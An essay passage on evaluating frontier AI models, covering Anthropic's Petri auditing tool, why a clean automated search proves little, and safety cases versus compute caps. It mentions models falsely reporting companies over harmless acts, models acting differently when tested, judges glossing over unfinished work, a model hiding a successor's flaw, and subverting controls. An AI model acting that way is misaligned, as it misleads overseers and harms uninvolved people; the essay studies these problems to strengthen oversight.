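AI systems can read millions of transcripts, which would be too many for six people. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses one model to test another. The auditor model plays users and invents documents and tools to put the tested model in awkward situations. A third model, the judge, reads the transcripts and picks out the worst behaviour for people to examine. In a first trial on 14 models, some tried to report imaginary companies for explicitly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets.

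When a search like this finds something, people can read the transcript and run the test again. They still have to judge from that evidence whether the behaviour would occur in real use or occurred only because the model detected that it was being tested.

A search that finds nothing is much harder to check. The judge may share the tested model's flaw, especially if one company trained both in the same way. For example, if that training taught both models to make unfinished work sound complete, the judge may see nothing wrong with a misleading report. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using another company's model as the judge would help less than one might hope. An older model is less likely to share a new flaw but more likely to miss a subtle one.

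Developers can test the search itself with planted flaws, as Anthropic did with its four teams. Suppose it finds 90% of them and raises no false alarms. If people thought there was a 20% chance that a new model had a serious flaw, a clean result would reduce that to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

But if the searching model has the same blind spots and would miss half of all natural flaws, the chance falls only to 11%. We can't tell from planted flaws which of these figures is right, because natural flaws may be harder to find. And a model that acts to protect its successor could find a flaw and not report it.

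AI searches can therefore do some of the work of a long trial in days, and their results are most trustworthy when they find a flaw. A search that finds no flaws shouldn't be enough to approve a use in which one failure could not be undone. Approving such a use also requires evidence that doesn't depend on the searching model's honesty.

### Safety cases

Developers still have to combine the evidence from all these sources to decide whether to deploy. Companies in aviation and nuclear power often present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that starts with a main claim. For an AI model, that claim might be "this model will not sabotage our research during the next three months". The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones, then gives the evidence and assumptions behind each.

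Apollo Research's four questions at OpenAI fit this pattern. The model probably isn't subverting its controls if training didn't encourage subversion, strong tests couldn't provoke it, nobody saw it in internal use, and the reasoning behind it would have been detectable. A critic can attack any one of these claims, or argue that all four could be true and the conclusion still false. A critic who reads only that a model "passed our safety tests" has much less to examine.

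OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that companies should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

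Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also follows the example of aviation. It proposes that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high standards. On this view, the developer bears the burden of proof, and a model shouldn't be in use if nobody can make a good argument that it is safe.

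The AI Futures Project argues in a post that this is currently the wrong way to set the pace of AI development. Lifland writes that contested judgement calls about blocking models seem impossible to avoid, given the current state of the science. His group prefers its cap on computing power, which an auditor can check without deciding whether any model is safe.

Ajeya Cotra has similar doubts about the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she says it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims, because companies don't yet make claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that researchers can work out what good standards would be.

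This objection is strongest against treating a safety case as permission to deploy. A company under pressure to release a model can nearly always produce a plausible argument, and reviewers without settled methods will struggle to reject it. METR's review in May is a mild example. The conclusion was probably right, but the argument for it was poor and could just as easily have supported a false conclusion.

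A cap has the opposite weakness, because it slows everyone down but could still let a company release a model that its own staff had good reason to fear. A country could combine the two rules by using a cap to set the normal speed and blocking any model whose safety case fails. A successful safety case would not exempt anyone from the cap.

Lifland takes a similar position. He supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and he thinks the government should be able to block releases and internal use. He expects many huge problems with that power, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. The case for such a power is especially strong for irreversible failures, because a company that wrongly holds a model back can release it later.
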